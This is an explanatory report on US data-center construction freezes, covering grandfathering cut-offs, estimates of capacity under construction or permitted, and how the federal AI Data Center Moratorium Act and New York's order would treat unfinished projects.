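# Data Centers Already Permitted or Under Construction When a US Construction Freeze Begins

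## What is a construction freeze, and what does building a data center involve?

A data center is a large building, or a group of them, that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Those built for artificial intelligence hold specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. A construction freeze is a law or order that stops data-center building, or the permits for it, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Lawmakers and the press usually call it a "moratorium". Unlike a ban, a freeze has a planned end, though one can turn into the other. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet.

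Any freeze has to deal with projects that have already begun. Grandfathering means exempting projects that had reached a specified stage before the new rule took effect. The cut-off event is the step a project must have reached to qualify, such as an application, a permit, the first construction work or the first delivery of power. Turner Lee and West report in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because the bill did not exempt one particular project.

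### Who can impose a freeze, and why

Most freezes so far are local, because towns and counties control zoning and much of the approval process. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a policy group that favors such limits, lists 180 days in Coweta County, Georgia, and six months in Prince George's County, Maryland, as typical cases. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the country's first statewide pause on large data centers, for up to a year, according to King (2026), *Gov. Hochul orders a pause on data centers in New York*. Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order* reports that the order suspends a state agency's environmental permits for new "hyperscale" projects, the industry's term for the largest facilities. A freeze can also block grid connections, as when a moratorium kept new data centers from connecting to the network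 of AEP Ohio, an electric utility, until July 2025.

Congress could freeze construction nationwide. The AI Now Institute supports this, arguing that developers respond to a local freeze by moving to a neighboring jurisdiction. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi.

Local campaigns are mostly about electricity bills, water and land, while people concerned with AI risk see a freeze as a way to slow AI development. Training a more capable model generally takes more computation, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that larger single sites make such training easier. By its count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If nobody may build a larger site, that growth should slow. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data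 Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explicitly presents the federal bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up". It also cites remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in favor of slowing down if others did the same, though those remarks concerned AI development in general and did not endorse a halt to construction. A freeze would also take time to have an effect, since existing data centers would keep running and exempt ones would keep opening.

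### The political situation in early December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026, and Congress has not passed it. States and localities have moved faster. Besides New York, Texas has paused new grid approvals and state permits since August. Counts of local measures vary depending on what they include. In March, the federal bill's sponsors cited more than 100 local moratoriums. By October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported more than 300, while Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of places with a moratorium or ban much higher. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a tally of over 530 local laws, which includes laws that only restrict data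 centers. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found in August that most local moratoriums are pauses while officials write standards.

After the November elections, nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or already imposed a pause, according to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. The largest is Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won after pledging an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants a pause on all new construction. Ohio's Amy Acton backs a conditional moratorium but has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio, so the new governors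 will have to bargain over the rules that would end a pause. Thomas expects delays for projects that have not broken ground and considers those already under construction less exposed.

### Megawatts, gigawatts and chips

The industry measures a data center by its capacity, the most electricity it can draw at once. Actual consumption typically averages 60–80% of capacity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The average large project in the pipeline, meaning all capacity that companies have announced but not yet switched on, is 62 MW, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). The biggest AI sites are more than ten times that size. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, and San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

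A data center's "power" can mean either facility power or IT power. Facility power is what the entire site can draw. IT power is the smaller part that reaches the computers, after cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In late November 2026, the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks around the world had 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio varies by owner, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Press releases often give a figure without specifying which kind it is. The 1.4 GW that the developer Vantage reports for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is IT power; Epoch AI estimates the facility power at about 2 GW. Adding up announced figures without checking which kind they are can produce a total that is off by a third or more.

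Power converts into chips fairly directly. The campus at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each of them 103 MW of IT power, and the first holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the memory, networking and other hardware around it. For one gigawatt of facility power:

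- 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 770 MW of IT power
- 770 MW ÷ 2.1 kW per chip ≈ 370,000 chips

Figures from a second site lead to nearly the same estimate. According to a company filing, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, use 210 MW of server power, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts to 239 MW of IT power. At that rate, a gigawatt supports about 350,000 chips. If the gigawatt counted only IT power, the Abilene figures would give about 485,000.

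Because chips differ, Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. A gigawatt of facility power equipped like Abilene comes to about 950,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects 4.2 million from 2 GW at Shackelford County, due in late 2028, which is over twice as many per gigawatt. The projection assumes that chips keep getting more efficient. Counting gigawatts therefore understates the computing power that late-finishing projects would add.

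### From empty land to a running data center

A developer first needs land, and a large campus needs a lot of it. Vantage, for example, is putting ten buildings on 1,200 acres in Shackelford County. The developer must then satisfy zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. How long this takes depends on the county, whether the parcel already allows industrial use, and how strongly neighbors oppose the project.

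Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of building a data center. "Time to power" is the time from a developer's first request for a connection to the date the utility can deliver, including the utility's studies, equipment orders, new lines and substations, and regulatory approval. The national average is now four years, up from 12–18 months in 2022, according to industry figures in Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Many developers avoid this wait by building gas plants on site, as at least three of the seven US campuses in OpenAI's Stargate program do. At Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, applied for an air permit for its gas turbines in January 2025 and finished 360 MW of generating capacity a year later, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-center and power projects.

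Even a site on the grid normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. It typically needs water and building permits too. Work can start before all of these approvals are in place. The first building shell at Abilene was already standing when Crusoe applied for its turbine permit. At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a campus for Anthropic, an air-permit filing for the last fourteen buildings came in May 2026, more than two years after land clearing began. A "permitted" campus may therefore have every approval it will need, or only those for its first few buildings.

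Developers also need financing. Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Ownership is often split. Meta, for example, owns 20% of Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest and lease the campus to Meta. The parties agreed to this years before the campus's expected completion around 2032. Developers negotiate financing and leases while they seek permits, so these talks have no standard length of their own.

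Physical work begins with land clearing, the first step visible to satellites. Next come the foundations and then the shell, which is the finished building without its servers, cooling and power equipment. A shell takes 18–24 months in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor, though Axios reports only 12–18 months for construction as a whole. The leading AI builders are quicker. Abilene's first shell was complete about six months after land clearing began. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the time from the start of vertical construction to operation at 12 months for the first two buildings, the fastest Cleanview had measured. New Carlisle's first sixteen buildings took a year and ten months from early foundation work to operation.

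Fit-out is the installation of power, cooling and computing equipment inside the shell. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. Two buildings at New Carlisle had nearly complete roofs in December 2025, but crews were still working on their generators and cooling in June 2026, and Epoch dates their opening to October. The last step is energization, when a building first receives the power it needs to run. Some companies call a site operational once it draws power, and others only when the computers are online.

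The largest campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The 1-year figure was a company's projection for Colossus 2, which the site has since missed by a few months. The table shows timelines for three campuses, with New Carlisle's dates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The gigawatt dates are approximate because they come from multiplying Epoch's estimates of IT power by its ratios for facility power.

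| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | About 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | By June 2026 (under 16 months) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) |

Colossus 2 had a head start because SpaceXAI began with an existing building and could go almost straight to fit-out. All three timelines start at land clearing and leave out any time the developers had already spent on land, zoning and power.

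These campuses open building by building, so the choice of cut-off event matters a great deal. In mid-January 2026, Abilene had two buildings in operation and a third with its power and cooling equipment apparently in place. A fourth had most of its chillers, and the other four had few or none. A freeze beginning that week would have held the campus to 206 MW of IT power if the cut-off event were energization, but would have allowed all 824 MW, and four times the compute, if it were land clearing. A national freeze would raise the same problem at hundreds of sites, and its effect on frontier AI would depend on the cut-off event and on how much compute had already passed it.

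## How much US capacity is already permitted, financed or under construction?

Developers have roughly 60 GW of data-center capacity under construction in the United States and have announced five or six times as much. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data centers have no equivalent of the public, downloadable queues that list planned power plants. Private firms compile their own lists from permits, company statements, satellite images and leasing records, and they disagree about which projects to include.

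### The main counts

The most recent figure comes from Cleanview, whose tracker showed 56.7 GW under construction nationwide on November 4, 2026, according to Thomas, who does not define "under construction." Two counts for all of North America are close to that figure. The property broker JLL counted 66 GW in mid-2026, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026). Bernstein, an investment research firm, counted 58.6 GW in April, up from 21.3 GW a year earlier, according to *数据中心项目管道* (Dillard, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of its monthly tracker. Both counts include Canada, so the US portion of each is somewhat smaller.

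Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, also tracks projects at earlier stages. *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* (Connelly, 2026) reports that the firm had counted 331 GW of disclosed US capacity by the first quarter of 2026, with 43% in active development. About 53% of the projects were past permitting, but they made up only 32% of the capacity, or 106 GW. So projects that still needed permits were, on average, about 2.4 times as large as those that had them.

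SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, sorts capacity by the year it should open. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), it expects 33.8 GW in its top 20 states in 2027, of which about three-quarters, or 25 GW, is already under construction. For 2028 it expects another 62.2 GW nationwide, most of which developers have not started. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of 60 GW under construction in its subtitle, but this may be a worldwide total because the article is about the global buildout.

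Synergy Research Group counts about 45 GW of planned US capacity from 74 companies, according to Fierce Network's *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029* (2026). This figure measures IT power and equals about 58 GW of facility power at the average facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW installed by 2030, including capacity already operating.

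| Source | Date | Capacity | Area and unit | Method and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (Cleanview) | November 2026 | 56.7 GW under construction | US, kind of power unspecified | Air permits, company filings and websites, local news; "under construction" undefined |
| Steele (JLL) | Mid-2026 | 66 GW under construction | North America, unspecified | Broker's market data, including 28 GW that owners are building for themselves; undefined |
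| Dillard (Bernstein) | April 2026 | 58.6 GW under construction | North America, unspecified | Facility-level data from the firm Aterio |
| Barkin and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | November 2026 | About 25 GW under construction and due in 2027 | Top 20 states, unspecified | Satellite images and public filings |
| Connelly (Wood Mackenzie) | First quarter of 2026 | 331 GW disclosed, 106 GW past permitting | US, unspecified | Project disclosures, sorted by stage |
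| Fierce Network (Synergy) | July 2026 | About 45 GW planned | US, IT power | Known future projects of 74 companies |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 118 GW installed by 2030 | US, unspecified | Forecast from announced projects and development times |

### Why the totals differ so much

The largest totals come from grid queues, the lists of customers who have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. In August 2026 the Texas governor's office cited more than 474 GW of pending requests, about 90% of them for data centers (Fortune, 2026). The state's all-time peak demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis examined the same queue in April, when it held 410 GW, and classed 311 GW as "phantom" data-center demand. It put such requests nationwide at over 1,000 GW (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*).

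Much of the capacity in the queues is double counted. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A company that wants one 500 MW data center and applies in four places adds 2 GW to the queues. Texas now requires applicants to prove they control the site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests have slowed. But a $100,000 fee is small compared with a project worth billions, so developers can still afford to apply at several sites.

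Lists of announced projects avoid some of this duplication, but they include many plans with no tenant, power supply or financing. A company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no later news of it and no physical progress in satellite images. According to BloombergNEF, 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW among those 52, belong to companies that have never built a data center. By late 2025 the median developer in that group was proposing a project 8.7 times as large as any it had delivered.

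Trackers can also count a whole campus when its developer has begun only one building. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, plans 1.2 GW and broke ground in November 2025 on a first phase of 50 MW. By June 2026, work on that building's shell had not started. Depending on its counting rule, a tracker could list the site as having 1.2 GW, 50 MW or no capacity under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that all 1.2 GW would open in 2026, which the company had never claimed.

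Counts also depend on which markets they cover. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported 25.3 GW under construction across the Americas in June, citing a report that analyzed 39 markets. JLL's total is more than twice as high, partly because it includes owner-occupied buildings. JLL also places 77% of capacity under development in "frontier" markets such as West Texas and Louisiana, and a survey of established markets would miss most of that frontier capacity. For existing capacity, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, gave 10.9 GW in that broker's primary markets in the first half of 2026, while S&P Global counted 62.2 GW nationwide in March.

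The choice between IT and facility power explains less of the disagreement. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold 2026) reports just over 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025, or about 30 GW of facility power. Bernstein's figure three months later was 42.1 GW for North America alone.

Early counts for recent quarters also tend to be too low, because trackers learn of projects late. Wood Mackenzie first reported 25 GW of new US projects for the last quarter of 2025 and has since revised that upward, as the American Public Power Association notes. Wood Mackenzie then reported a 19% fall to 36 GW for the first quarter of 2026, which implies a revised figure of about 44 GW for the quarter before. Even after that revision, additions had fallen in both quarters since their peak of over 60 GW in the third quarter of 2025.

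### When the capacity is due

Goldman Sachs estimates that US data center capacity grew by 6.4 GW in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025. The schedules it uses show 13.6 GW opening in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. Its 2027 figure is close to SemiAnalysis's 33.8 GW for 20 states.

Forecasts for later years differ much more. BloombergNEF expects the capacity of the largest cloud companies to triple by 2035 and everyone else's to nearly quintuple, which implies just under 50 GW in operation today. Reaching 118 GW by 2030 would then mean adding about 70 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 96 GW in 2027 and 2028 alone. S&P Global is in between, with growth of about 90 GW from March 2026 to 2030. BloombergNEF attributes its lower forecast to energy constraints. It estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in a year, so faster growth depends on developers building their own gas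 plants. But its 2030 forecast is 52% higher than the one it published in December 2025, so it may have been too cautious then.

Goldman Sachs reports that only about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters have historically opened on time. It expects this to fall to around 60% for capacity scheduled in the coming year and 50% over two years. The bank's 2026 total may already allow for these delays. It gives 2.2 GW for the first quarter and 11.5 GW for the rest of the year "after adjusting" for risk, which add up to roughly the 13.6 GW it elsewhere calls scheduled. Cutting that total by 40% to reflect the 60% on-time rate could therefore count the same delays twice.

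A freeze threatens projects that have not started construction more than those that are running late. A half-finished building that slips from 2027 to 2028 would still be exempt if the cut-off were any milestone before energization. The 8 or 9 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 but developers have not started building is more exposed, as is more than half of the 62.2 GW it expects in 2028. Some of the unstarted 2027 capacity would probably miss that year even without a freeze. BloombergNEF's averages imply that construction takes 2.3 years for the largest cloud companies and 2.7 years for others, though the leading AI builders have been much faster.

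### The 2026 dispute over delays

In early 2026 many people repeated the claim that developers would delay or cancel half of the year's data centers. The claim began with Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. Its database covered 777 data centers worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, and Sightline judged that 30–50% of that capacity would probably not open by the end of the year.

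Sightline based its estimate on how little construction it could find. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that only 5 GW was under construction, while up to 11 GW showed no signs of it. Because the projects take 12–18 months to build, those not begun by February were unlikely to finish by December. Latitude Media (2026) reported that developers had not disclosed a power source for a quarter of the projects. Sightline also pointed to 2025, when developers delayed 26% of the 110 projects due that year.

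On April 1 Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, which showed 12 GW due in 2026 and about 5 GW of that under construction. (Futurism (2026) gives the share as a third, which would be 4 GW.) For 2027, Sightline had 21.5 GW due and 6.3 GW started, or about 29%. Other outlets soon reported this as a story about cancellations, but Sightline had recorded only nine canceled projects, about 1% of its database. The claim resurfaced in July as a finding by another firm, Currence, described in Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Currence's figures of 777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction are identical to Sightline's, so they aren't a second count.

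SemiAnalysis replied in June with two objections. The first was that Sightline had missed most of the construction. SemiAnalysis uses software trained on satellite images to identify building work, and checks the results against local permits and utility filings. It found that two large technology companies alone were building more than 5 GW for their own use, not counting projects by outside developers. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspected that Sightline's list leaned toward projects with big public announcements, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule.

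SemiAnalysis also objected that almost all of the US capacity not yet under construction, about 7 GW by Sightline's figures, should never have been scheduled for 2026. It said new developers had announced dates that no experienced builder would have believed, and its own forecast put those projects in 2028 or later. Its forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months. Its forecast for leased buildings had changed by less than 5%, though this stability doesn't show that either forecast was accurate.

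Later data support SemiAnalysis on the amount of construction. Bernstein's tracker, which uses Aterio's data, showed 52.1 GW under way in North America in March. That includes projects due well after 2027, but it is still several times the roughly 11 GW that Sightline had found for 2026 and 2027 combined. JLL reports that Dallas–Fort Worth completed more than 2 GW in the first half of the year and Austin–San Antonio another 1.7 GW. Together, these two Texas markets completed nearly 4 GW, compared with Sightline's 5 GW for the whole country over the full year.

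Sightline's estimate of delays has more support, however. Goldman Sachs, whose data also come from Aterio, expects about 40% of capacity scheduled for the next year to be late. SemiAnalysis also describes many delays. A New Jersey data center that its developer had promised in four months took 10 or 11, and permit problems and the lack of a gas pipeline pushed an Oracle campus in New Mexico to 2029. Sightline and SemiAnalysis mostly agree that the unstarted projects would not open in 2026, but disagree about whether to call them delayed or leave them out of the schedule from the start.

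Each way of counting has gaps. Trackers that rely on announcements miss companies that build quietly. Cleanview notes, for example, that Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC to hide its involvement. Air permits can reveal such projects, but a permit may cover only part of a campus and does not prove that work has begun. Brokers' lease data misses companies that build for themselves. Satellite images show foundations, roofs and chillers, but not contracts or the servers inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a comparison of images of two sites with the companies' announced milestones, which left some questions that imagery could not settle. Epoch AI uses images and documents and lists a planned site only after construction starts, but it covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

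Sightline, SemiAnalysis and Cleanview sell their data and advertise subscriptions alongside their findings, and JLL earns fees from the market it describes. SemiAnalysis has an interest in making cheaper trackers look careless. Its strongest claim, about the two companies with more than 5 GW, comes from a proprietary model that outsiders can't check, although Aterio's separate data are consistent with it.

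### Does cleared land mean a project will go ahead?

Cancellations mostly affect projects that have not begun. In the typical case, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a county rejects a rezoning request before the developer has ordered equipment or secured power. They consider a project fairly safe once it has at least two of the following: secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. BloombergNEF finds that the gap in risk between experienced and inexperienced developers has historically narrowed once construction begins.

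SynMax, which sells satellite-based tracking of energy projects, reports in *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* that it has never seen a developer cancel a data center after clearing the land. If that holds, land clearing would be a useful sign of commitment months before a building appears.

Cleared sites may still go unfinished, even if few have been canceled so far. Most of the current construction is recent, so many cleared sites have not had time to fail. Bernstein's total under construction nearly tripled in the year to April 2026. Even zero cancellations among 100 sites would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. A developer can also leave a site idle for years without canceling it. SynMax notes that the gap between clearing and the first structure can be long, and that its estimates of completion dates become more precise once a structure goes up. At Lordstown, Ohio, one of OpenAI's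 Stargate sites, satellite images from February 2026 showed some cleared land but no large-scale data-center construction, and Epoch AI gives no completion date.

Clearing land is also a poor guide to how much a developer will build. It costs very little next to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power, and a developer may clear space for ten buildings with money for only two. The evidence that clearing predicts construction comes from a period when clearing brought no legal advantage. If a freeze exempted every cleared site, developers would have a reason to clear land early, and cleared land would become weaker evidence that they intended to build. A first structure is a better marker because it costs more and is harder to fake, though it would leave out genuine projects in their first months.

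### Commitments on sites where building has not begun

Companies commit money to data centers well before construction, most clearly through leases. Tenants or owners have claimed 95% of the 66 GW that JLL counts under construction, and tenants who sign now are contracting for 2028 delivery. JLL also reports that companies took up 25 GW in North America in the first half of 2026, almost twice what Goldman Sachs expects US data centers to add in the entire year. Much of that 25 GW must therefore be in buildings that are unfinished or do not exist yet.

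From January to mid-October 2026, companies signed slightly under $1 trillion in binding, non-cancellable data-center leases, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The subtitle of their article gives $1.3 trillion for all lease contracts, perhaps because it includes non-binding agreements. Neither figure is specific to the United States or separates buildings under construction from empty land.

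Lending is harder to tie to particular sites. Steele reports that JLL expects more than $700 billion in permanent debt over 30 months. A freeze could reduce that borrowing, because permanent loans usually replace construction loans after a building is finished. Companies raised $250 billion through AI-related bonds in the first half of 2026. A large technology company can generally spend bond money on any project it likes, whereas a construction loan is tied to one.

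Large technology companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, because several major manufacturers have no free slots for three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a slot. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next customer. A company with several sites could presumably also move the equipment to one that a freeze did not affect. Equipment orders are therefore good evidence that a company will build somewhere, but weaker evidence that it will build at a particular site.

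Agreements with utilities are the largest category. US utilities have signed construction or supply agreements for 195 GW of large new loads, according to Connelly, and another 107 GW is in advanced talks. The 195 GW may include some factories and other large users. It is roughly three times the capacity under construction, so many customers have signed for sites where little or nothing has been built. Wood Mackenzie has high confidence in just over a third of the utility commitments in PJM, the grid region from New Jersey to Illinois. In Texas, it classes 86% as speculative or still in early studies.

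Developers that generate their own power can sometimes skip the utility. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, such sites should have about 3 GW running by the end of 2026, and another 10 GW could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule. Cleanview doubts that all of them will. A signed tenant makes a project more likely to be finished, but the project may still lack an air permit or gas pipeline.

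### Capacity by stage

The table below combines these sources into a rough range for each stage. The stages overlap, so the rows cannot be summed. Cleanview's announced total of about 387 GW is inferred from its finding that 158.6 GW is 41% of the national pipeline. Wood Mackenzie counts 106 GW past permitting, and subtracting the capacity under construction leaves 40–49 GW that is permitted but not under construction. This range is approximate because the two figures come from different firms and dates, and the permitted total may include buildings that have since opened.

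The range for nearly complete projects is based on 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. Most are over halfway done, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. SemiAnalysis forecasts about 50 GW of new capacity worldwide that year, two-thirds of it in its top 20 US states. If the 40 campuses are split the same way, about 16 GW is in the United States; if all 40 are in the United States, the figure is 24 GW. Including smaller sites would raise these estimates, and excluding the less advanced campuses would lower them.

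| Stage | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested a grid connection | Over 1,000 GW | Knuhtsen and colleagues; includes many duplicates |
| Announced | 295–387 GW | Dillard (North America) to Thomas; Connelly has 331 GW |
| Signed a utility agreement | Up to 195 GW | Connelly; may include other large users |
| In active development | 132–142 GW | "Approximately 40%" in the American Public Power Association account, 43% in Connelly |
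| Past permitting, including projects under construction | About 106 GW | Connelly; single source |
| Permitted but not begun | Roughly 40–49 GW | 106 GW minus capacity under construction |
| Under construction | 57–66 GW | Thomas to Steele (North America); the narrower count in Data Centre Magazine is 25 GW |
| Under construction and due in 2027 | About 25 GW | Barkin and colleagues; top 20 states only |
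| Nearly complete | Roughly 16–24 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues; 40 large campuses, US share estimated |

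## Where do freeze proposals draw the line between new and existing projects?

The federal bill would halt both new AI data centers and those already under construction, even if they are nearly finished, although its sponsors and much of the press describe it as a halt to new data centers. Most state and local freezes are narrower. They stop officials from issuing permits, so a developer who already has every permit can usually keep building. The wording of a freeze therefore determines how much of the 57–66 GW under construction, and of the 40–49 GW permitted but not begun, would go ahead.

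### The federal bill

Under section 3(b) of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The bill's title refers only to a moratorium on "the construction of new data centers", and the heading of section 3 also mentions only new ones, but section 3(b) is the clause that would have legal force.

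Because "commence" already covers projects that have not started, "proceed" must cover construction that is already under way. Under this reading, a freeze in mid-January 2026 would have stopped work on the six buildings at Abilene that were not yet in operation.

The bill has no grandfathering clause for projects with permits, contracts, foundations or finished roofs, and no grace period or hardship waiver. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but could not exempt a project. The bill sets no fines, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer who kept building.

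A developer could argue that the bill bans only the construction of new data centers and the upgrading of existing ones. A half-finished building might then count as existing, while finishing it would count as construction rather than upgrading, so neither ban would apply. This argument is weak because it gives the word "proceed" almost no effect. Courts sometimes use a bill's title to interpret an unclear clause, but "new or existing" is fairly clear. A court might still protect started projects on other grounds.

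The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that required federal review of AI products, spread the economic gains to workers and limited the local harms of data centers, and one of those laws expressly ended the freeze. Because it has no end date, a project halted when construction had reached the roof could sit idle for years.

Most public descriptions of the bill miss its effect on unfinished projects. Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* describes a pause on "all new data center construction", which could mean new projects or any further building. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*, a law firm's guide for the industry, also describes a moratorium on new construction. Some of this confusion probably comes from *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary in which the ban covers "all new AI data center projects".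 The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the summary's sentence as the legislative text. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), also by a law firm, correctly describes a halt on both new and existing data centers.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, three months after the Senate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same title and the same wording in section 3, including "new or existing". The sponsors had time to correct that phrase, so a drafting slip is less likely, but this doesn't prove that they want to stop half-built projects. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)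 describes a halt to new data centers and to "the expansion of existing data centers", and does not mention unfinished ones.

### Which buildings the bill covers

The bill treats everything on one site, or on connected sites, as a single data center if the same company owns, operates or controls it. Such a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of these conditions:

- Companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill does not define that phrase or set a minimum size.
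- Its rated capacity or peak load is more than 20 MW, and its design or equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or cools the hardware with liquid.

Twenty kilowatts per rack is a low threshold for AI hardware. At Abilene's 2.1 kilowatts per chip, a rack with ten chips would exceed it. An older cloud data center with air cooling and 10-kilowatt racks would not meet the power-and-cooling condition even at 100 MW, but the bill would still cover it if its owner ran AI models there at scale. A 25 MW university supercomputer with liquid cooling would be covered even if nobody used it for AI, since the bill has no exemption for research.

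The power-and-cooling condition matters most for unfinished buildings because a building designed for dense racks or liquid cooling meets it before opening. Nearly every large AI campus now under construction has such a design. The AI-use condition is written in the present tense, so a developer could argue that a half-built data center doesn't meet it because nobody is using it yet.

### What "upgrading" could mean

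The bill does not define "upgrading" either. The narrowest plausible meaning, given in Ocasio-Cortez's press release, is expanding an existing data center, for instance by adding a building or drawing more power. A broader meaning would include installing new cooling or electrical equipment in an existing building. The broadest would also include replacing old chips with better ones.

The text gives some support to the broadest meaning, because it defines a data center as including its equipment, such as server racks. Installing better racks therefore arguably upgrades the data center. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one would more naturally count as a repair.

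Whether a freeze lets owners replace chips could matter as much as how it treats unfinished buildings. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so if owners could still replace chips, total compute could keep growing without new buildings. If they could not, the country's AI data centers would stay roughly as they were on the day the freeze was enacted, apart from repairs and better software.

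The bill more clearly bars fitting out a finished but empty shell. It counts equipment as part of the data center, so installing the first servers would be either construction or upgrading, and the bill bars both.

### New York: a line for each permit

New York's order of July 14, 2026 restricts the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, not builders. The department must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centers of 50 MW or more. According to *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026), this covers new applications and pending ones that the department had not yet judged complete. An application is complete when the department has the information it needs to begin its full review, so a project can pass this cut-off long before it has a permit.

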